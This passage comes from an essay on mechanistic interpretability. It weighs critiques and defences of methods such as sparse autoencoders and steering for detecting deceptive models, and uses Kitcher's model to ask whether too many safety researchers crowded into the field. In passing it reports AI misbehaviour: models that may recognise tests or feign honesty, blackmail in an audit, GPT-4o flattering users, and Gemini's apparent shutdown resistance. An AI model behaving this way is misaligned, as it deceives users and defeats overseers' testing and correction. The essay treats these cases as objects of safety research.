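His main reason was that current tools make errors and miss things, so a model may still be deceptive when they find nothing. Researchers also have no confirmed examples of a highly capable deceptive model to test their tools on. He thought behavioural tests had serious weaknesses too, since a capable model might recognise them. He therefore recommended using both methods, along with other safeguards, in the hope that they would not all fail in the same way.

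A developer who relied on autoencoder features in the experiments on harmful requests would have lost some of the information needed to recognise such requests in a new form, and tests on familiar prompts would not have revealed the loss. The linear probe did much better, but it was trained on thousands of labelled examples, and nobody has comparable examples of deception by future models.

Nobody has yet shown how to turn a failure to find deception into strong evidence that a model is honest, which an auditor would need to approve the model. Defenders of the field have mostly argued instead that unreliable evidence is still worth having, and Nanda agrees.

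### Potts's defence

That August, Potts (2025) gave one of the fullest replies to these criticisms in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which he wrote for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire. He was defending the field after his work on AxBench had helped produce some of the strongest evidence against one of its favourite methods.

Potts disagrees that networks are too complex to understand. He argues that people built them and can run them as closed, predictable systems, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on. He accepts that the present methods may be inadequate but sees this as a reason to look for better ones. The comparison with biology answers the claim that understanding is impossible in principle, but not the argument about rare cases, because biologists can make useful discoveries without guaranteeing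 that an organism will never behave in a certain way.

Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability has not improved AI. In 2013 two researchers used a method for explaining image networks to design a better network. Later, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design alternatives to transformers, and studies of how models represent word order helped make very long inputs possible. These cases show that research on how networks work can improve AI, and the induction heads example comes directly from the study of circuits. But Potts counts even informal analysis of models as interpretability. By that definition, the field has contributed to nearly every advance in AI, so his argument does not help anyone decide whether to fund work on circuits or autoencoders.

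Potts concedes the most on safety, where he says he still has no success story to point to. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour rather than from its circuits or activations, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published later that year, partly fills this gap, because steering revealed something about the model that the company's behavioural tests had missed. The audit would probably not satisfy Potts completely, since Anthropic did not use the internal analysis to fix the model.

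If his livelihood depended on judging whether a model was safe, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems to look for weaknesses in its behaviour. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to become less dependable as the stakes rise. He advised the field to find more practical successes and depend less on AI safety for its purpose.

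### Gao's case for the original ambition

Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* on 5 December 2025, within days of Google DeepMind's announcement. He argued that the field should still try to understand networks fully, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model that only pretends to be honest can behave just like one that is. He compared a mechanistic explanation to a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program instead of guessing from its output.

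He also disagreed that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can measure the size of the smallest circuit they can find that still does the task, and how accurately it matches the model. If circuits become smaller without becoming less accurate, the explanations are improving.

His main example was a project on weight-sparse models that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had published a month earlier. They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few others, instead of trying to interpret a network that had already been trained. For each of several simple programming tasks, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

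In one task, the model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head then used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second signal to the end of the text. The researchers could follow the whole process, much as Elhage and colleagues had done for induction heads.

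This answers the criticism that ambitious research has produced nothing new since autoencoders. It also avoids the main weakness of autoencoders, because the neurons are part of the model itself and researchers don't have to reconstruct its activations. But these models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Google DeepMind's team acknowledged the progress on these models but saw no sign that they would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems.

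Gao and his colleagues have also explored ways to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could use the sparse model to explain the other. Unless this works on large models, the method will explain only models that developers are unlikely to use. Even very small networks can be hard to explain. AlgZoo, a collection released in January 2026, included models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

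### Anthropic continues

Anthropic has kept more of the original programme than Google DeepMind, including autoencoders, though it too has adopted simple methods where they work.

According to Google DeepMind's post, Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries many methods until it understands what is happening. In one project, researchers spent a month or two asking what the "assistant" character in a language model is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then thought of a practical test, which was whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak.

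Lindsey finds such tests useful at the end of a project but is wary of letting them guide the research. Google DeepMind's team accepts that this approach has worked for him, and attributes his success partly to good judgement and partly to his access to new models that few others have examined. Researchers without that access may therefore find his approach harder to copy.

The work on Sonnet 4.5 illustrates his concern. The team began by asking what would happen if it steered the model towards believing that it was in real use. Stopping the model from mentioning tests would have been a natural proxy task, and several steering vectors did this completely. But some of those vectors did not make the model any more likely to resort to blackmail, so the researchers had to keep experimenting to understand what each vector had changed.

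## Does the pattern of growth look like fashion?

Researchers may join a field because it has good results or because many other researchers are joining it. If people chose mechanistic interpretability on its merits, most of them should have arrived after it had results, and they should have cut back on methods that failed tests. People outside the field should also be using its findings. If they were following a fashion, they probably arrived before there was much evidence, concentrated on one method and ignored poor results from it.

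None of these signs is conclusive. Some researchers have to start working on a method before it has produced results, and a method may be crowded because it is the best one. Two older theories about how scientists choose problems help explain how crowding happens and when it does harm.

### Cancer genes and ready-made tools

The sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed scientists and funders and watched researchers at work in their laboratories to study how American cancer research turned to molecular biology in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) defines a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem.

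She attributes the bandwagon to a package of theory and tools. The theory was that certain normal genes can turn into "oncogenes", which cause cancer. Its supporters claimed that it unified earlier research on viruses, chemicals, radiation and hormones. The tools were new methods for cutting, copying and reading DNA. By the early 1980s a biologist could learn these methods from a manual of recipes and order the materials by post. The package let scientists choose "doable" problems, meaning ones that a laboratory could solve quickly with skills it could afford to acquire, and that a funder would pay for.

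The US National Institutes of Health created a category for oncogene projects in 1983 and listed 54 of them, worth $5.5 million. Four years later it was funding 648, worth $103.2 million. Fujimura argues that by 1984 researchers were taking up oncogene research mainly because so many others had. One graduate student switched from immunology because his professor told him the funding was in oncogenes. A senior scientist blamed the career system, saying that a new assistant professor needs data quickly to win a grant and so adds a little to a popular subject instead of attempting a fundamental problem.

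Sparse autoencoders fit this description well, with superposition as the theory and the autoencoder as the tool. Google DeepMind gave away hundreds of trained autoencoders, much as one oncogene laboratory had a technician working full time to send other scientists the DNA samples they requested. In 2024 a newcomer could change an autoencoder's design, train it and measure whether it reconstructed activations more accurately. This was a doable problem, although better reconstruction turned out to be a poor guide to whether the features were useful.

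A scientific bandwagon can still form around sound research. J. Michael Bishop, one of the scientists who promoted the oncogene theory, shared a Nobel Prize for his work on these genes in 1989, the year after the study appeared. Fujimura left open whether packages of this kind explain bandwagons in other sciences. The resemblance helps explain how research on autoencoders could grow so fast, but it is not evidence that the research was a mistake.

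### When some people should back the weaker method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asks how a community should divide its effort between a promising method and a less promising one. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. If each of them sensibly picks the more promising method and it fails, nobody has tried the other.

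In the simplest version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds when n people work on it is

chance = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people join. Each new person raises the chance by less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one of the two methods will work, so their chances can be added.

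Suppose there are 100 researchers, p is 0.6 for method A and 0.3 for method B, and k is 0.05 for both:

| People on A | People on B | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 per cent |
| 90 | 10 | 71 per cent |
| 72 | 28 | 81 per cent |
| 57 | 43 | 83 per cent |
| 20 | 80 | 67 per cent |

When the first ten people leave method A, its chance of success falls by less than half a percentage point, because it had far more staff than it needed. On method B, the same ten people add about 12 points. The best split comes from Kitcher's formula:

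people on A = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) ÷ 2k = (5 + 0.69) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 57

Method A has too many researchers once more than 57 work on it, even though it is twice as likely to succeed. This threshold depends on N, the total number of researchers. With the same values of p and k, a group of 14 or fewer should put everyone on A. A field of ten people, Wiblin's rough figure for 2021, could therefore reasonably concentrate on one approach that would be too crowded with 200.

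Kitcher also shows that selfish researchers may divide themselves quite well between methods. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Crowding on a method lowers each person's chance of the prize, so some switch. In this example they stop when 72 people are left on A, which gives the community an 81 per cent chance of success, close to the best possible.

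Oncogene researchers had less reason to spread out across different ideas, because they could publish papers and win grants whether or not the theory led to a cure. Newcomers to interpretability were in a similar position, because they needed a finished piece of research to get a mentor or a job, and a small improvement to a popular method was enough.

In a second version of Kitcher's model, a method achieves little until enough people work on it. A researcher who switches from the crowded method on their own therefore gains nothing, so a large community can get stuck on it. Kitcher's solution is for laboratory heads to move whole groups at once. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something like this in 2025, when it moved away from autoencoders.

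The model assumes that researchers know roughly how likely each method is to succeed, which nobody knew about sparse autoencoders in 2023. It also treats people working on the same method as interchangeable. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) distinguishes mavericks from followers and finds that mavericks make followers more productive. It concludes that a mixture of the two is ideal in many areas of research, so having many followers is not necessarily a waste.

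### Which came first, the people or the results?

When newcomers began arriving in large numbers around 2023, the field already had several results that others could check, including the hand-built curve detectors, induction heads and the modular addition network. So they had good evidence that people could understand at least some parts of a neural network.

Researchers had much less evidence that this understanding was useful. In the winter of 2023–24, 44 per cent of MATS scholars were working on interpretability. This was about a year before the best-known practical comparisons and more than a year before Anthropic examined a model's internals as part of a release. That order is normal in most basic science, but many of these people had come to make AI safer, so they needed to know whether the methods worked better than simpler ones.

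### From October 2023 to early 2025

The strongest evidence of fashion is how quickly researchers took up sparse autoencoders. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite 11 works from 2024 as examples of the "flurry" that followed Anthropic's October 2023 paper. These came from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The three main comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods appeared 15 to 17 months after Anthropic's paper.

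Some of this delay was unavoidable, because researchers had to train good autoencoders before anyone could test them. AxBench, for example, used autoencoders Google DeepMind had released in the summer of 2024. Outsiders could run the comparison only because a company had already spent heavily on the method.

But researchers could make the comparisons with one good set of autoencoders and some simple baselines, such as the linear probes they had used for years, without a long series of improvements in reconstruction. In Kitcher's terms, the people refining the designs in 2024 would probably have added more by testing whether the features were useful, or by working on something else.

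### What happened after the tests

Some of the most experienced researchers changed direction quickly. Google DeepMind's team did so soon after its own disappointing results, and by the end of 2025 both Nanda and Open Philanthropy had steered people away from small improvements to autoencoders. Researchers who were only following fashion would have had no reason to publish evidence against their own method and then act on it.

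The field as a whole kept growing. The main workshop received two and a half times as many submissions in 2026 as in 2025, and Goodfire raised most of its money after the comparisons came out. This growth doesn't necessarily mean people ignored the results, since the comparisons tested only autoencoders, one of the field's methods. But autoencoder research continued too, and in August 2026 researchers were still publishing new ways to choose which features to use for steering.

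The move towards practical tasks could itself be a fashion. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this move. It argues that interpretability has drawbacks that black-box methods avoid, so researchers who keep only the work that beats those methods will lose the work that produces understanding. It recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the model or to improving its measured behaviour. The post gives a fair warning about what a practical test can miss, but it doesn't explain how a researcher who aims only at understanding would find out that a method had failed, which was the problem with autoencoders in 2024.

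### Do people outside the field use the findings?

The best evidence on this question concerns a broader field than mechanistic interpretability. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) measured the influence of "interpretability and analysis" research on natural language processing. It counted any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language models behave or work internally. This includes research on circuits and probes, but also studies of a model's limitations that never examine its internals.

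They started with every paper from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They used a classifier to predict the subject of papers from outside the two conferences, based on the title and abstract. They also surveyed 138 people in the spring of 2024, of whom 61 per cent did not work on interpretability or analysis.

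Interpretability papers were well cited. A randomly chosen one from 2023 had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation. Most of the citations came from other subjects, as they did for other kinds of paper. Among people who did not work on interpretability, 60 per cent said it gave them research ideas and 65 per cent said it had changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do.

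Papers sometimes cite work only to acknowledge it, so Mosbach and colleagues also read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside interpretability that had drawn heavily on one of the field's ten most-cited works. Over a third proposed a new method, for example to reduce bias. This is good evidence that outsiders use some of the research. But of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field, 28 had not drawn heavily on any interpretability work.

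The survey answers are similarly mixed. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called the research important, but most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, not impossible. While 72 per cent considered it very important for work on bias, 31 per cent considered it unimportant for engineering large language models.

People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better, or that outsiders may read only its best papers. In either case, the field's reputation depends partly on outsiders. The reaction to Cammarata's essay in 2026 followed the same pattern.

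This study can't settle whether mechanistic interpretability in particular is a fashion. It left out machine learning conferences, forums and Anthropic's website, where researchers published much of the work on circuits, and its papers end just as the rush into autoencoders began. The survey respondents were volunteers, and 41 per cent were PhD students. But the study does include some work from the circuits community, listing Elhage's idea of a residual stream among the influential ways of describing a model and the paper on the Mary-and-John circuit among the influential papers.

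One respondent complained that the survey asked whether the research was useful but not whether it was the best use of limited time. Critics in AI safety had already been asking the second question.

### The argument that too many people chose it

In August 2023, two months before Anthropic's autoencoder paper, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. He mainly argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For instance, researchers had noticed grokking by watching a network's accuracy, and only then looked inside for an explanation. He predicted that if a company ever discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely do so by prompting the model.

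Segerie also doubted that a list of features could show whether a model was dangerous. A feature for guns might mean only that the model can recognise a gun, and harmful behaviour might come from a combination of harmless parts. He thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work. He named alternatives he considered neglected, such as attacking models to find their weaknesses and building small examples of deceptive models to study.

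Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed. He replied under Segerie's post that this was the wrong way to reason about new scientific research, because a breakthrough can open up possibilities that nobody could have imagined. This is a good reason for some people to work on interpretability, but it applies to almost any basic research and doesn't help decide how many people should. In another reply, a reader objected that Segerie had listed his alternatives without arguing that they were more valuable. This objection is more damaging, because talent is misallocated only if it would be more valuable elsewhere.

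Potts worries about steering people away from a subject that later proves important, because he has seen several subjects go from obscurity to the centre of AI. One was neural networks, which researchers once mocked as a dead end. But people are more likely to remember unfashionable subjects that succeeded than ones that stayed dead ends, so these examples are weak evidence of interpretability's chances.

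Segerie's main claim has held up fairly well for autoencoders, and for Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown, which Google DeepMind explained without interpretability tools. The best counterexample is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is debatable because the audit relied on steering vectors, and Segerie had said he was unsure whether they counted as interpretability. He later admitted he had been too confident about autoencoders, which worked better than he expected, but he still thought demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and tests of dangerous abilities had done more for safety.

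The safety community engaged with his post. A month after it appeared, he debated Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, at a LessWrong community event (transcribed in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*). LessWrong also listed the post among its best of 2023. After the following winter's programme, but before the main practical comparisons existed, MATS decided to reduce the share of its scholars in mechanistic interpretability. That decision fits Kitcher's reasoning that an approach can have too many people working on it even if it is the most promising one.

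### What these people would otherwise have done

By 2025, perhaps a third of the people working full time on technical AI safety were doing interpretability, if the available headcounts are comparable. Whether that is too many depends on p and k for interpretability and for each alternative, which nobody can measure. Kitcher's model also assumes that only one method can succeed, but in AI safety, interpretability might improve other methods, for example by helping developers check whether they can trust a behavioural test.

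No one knows where the interpretability researchers would have gone instead. If all 200 or so had worked on other kinds of technical safety, those areas would have had about 600 people instead of 400. If only one in four had done so, and the rest had left safety or never entered it, the total would have been about 450. The lower figure is plausible, since many people said they chose interpretability partly because it was fun and easy to start. Segerie himself thought the best argument for interpretability was that it drew people towards AI safety.

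Saphra and Wiegreffe think the safety community may one day turn against mechanistic interpretability. If it does, they expect many researchers to leave the field and some of its funding to disappear, while other researchers carry on out of scientific curiosity. Where the people who left went next would be some evidence of what they might have worked on if they had never entered the field.

MATS could collect better evidence sooner by following applicants who narrowly missed a place in interpretability and comparing them with those who narrowly got one. If most of those who missed out moved to other safety research, interpretability's popularity probably did take people from other areas. If most of them left AI safety, interpretability was bringing in people whom the other areas would not have had. The comparison would show where people would otherwise have gone, but not which research was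 more valuable.
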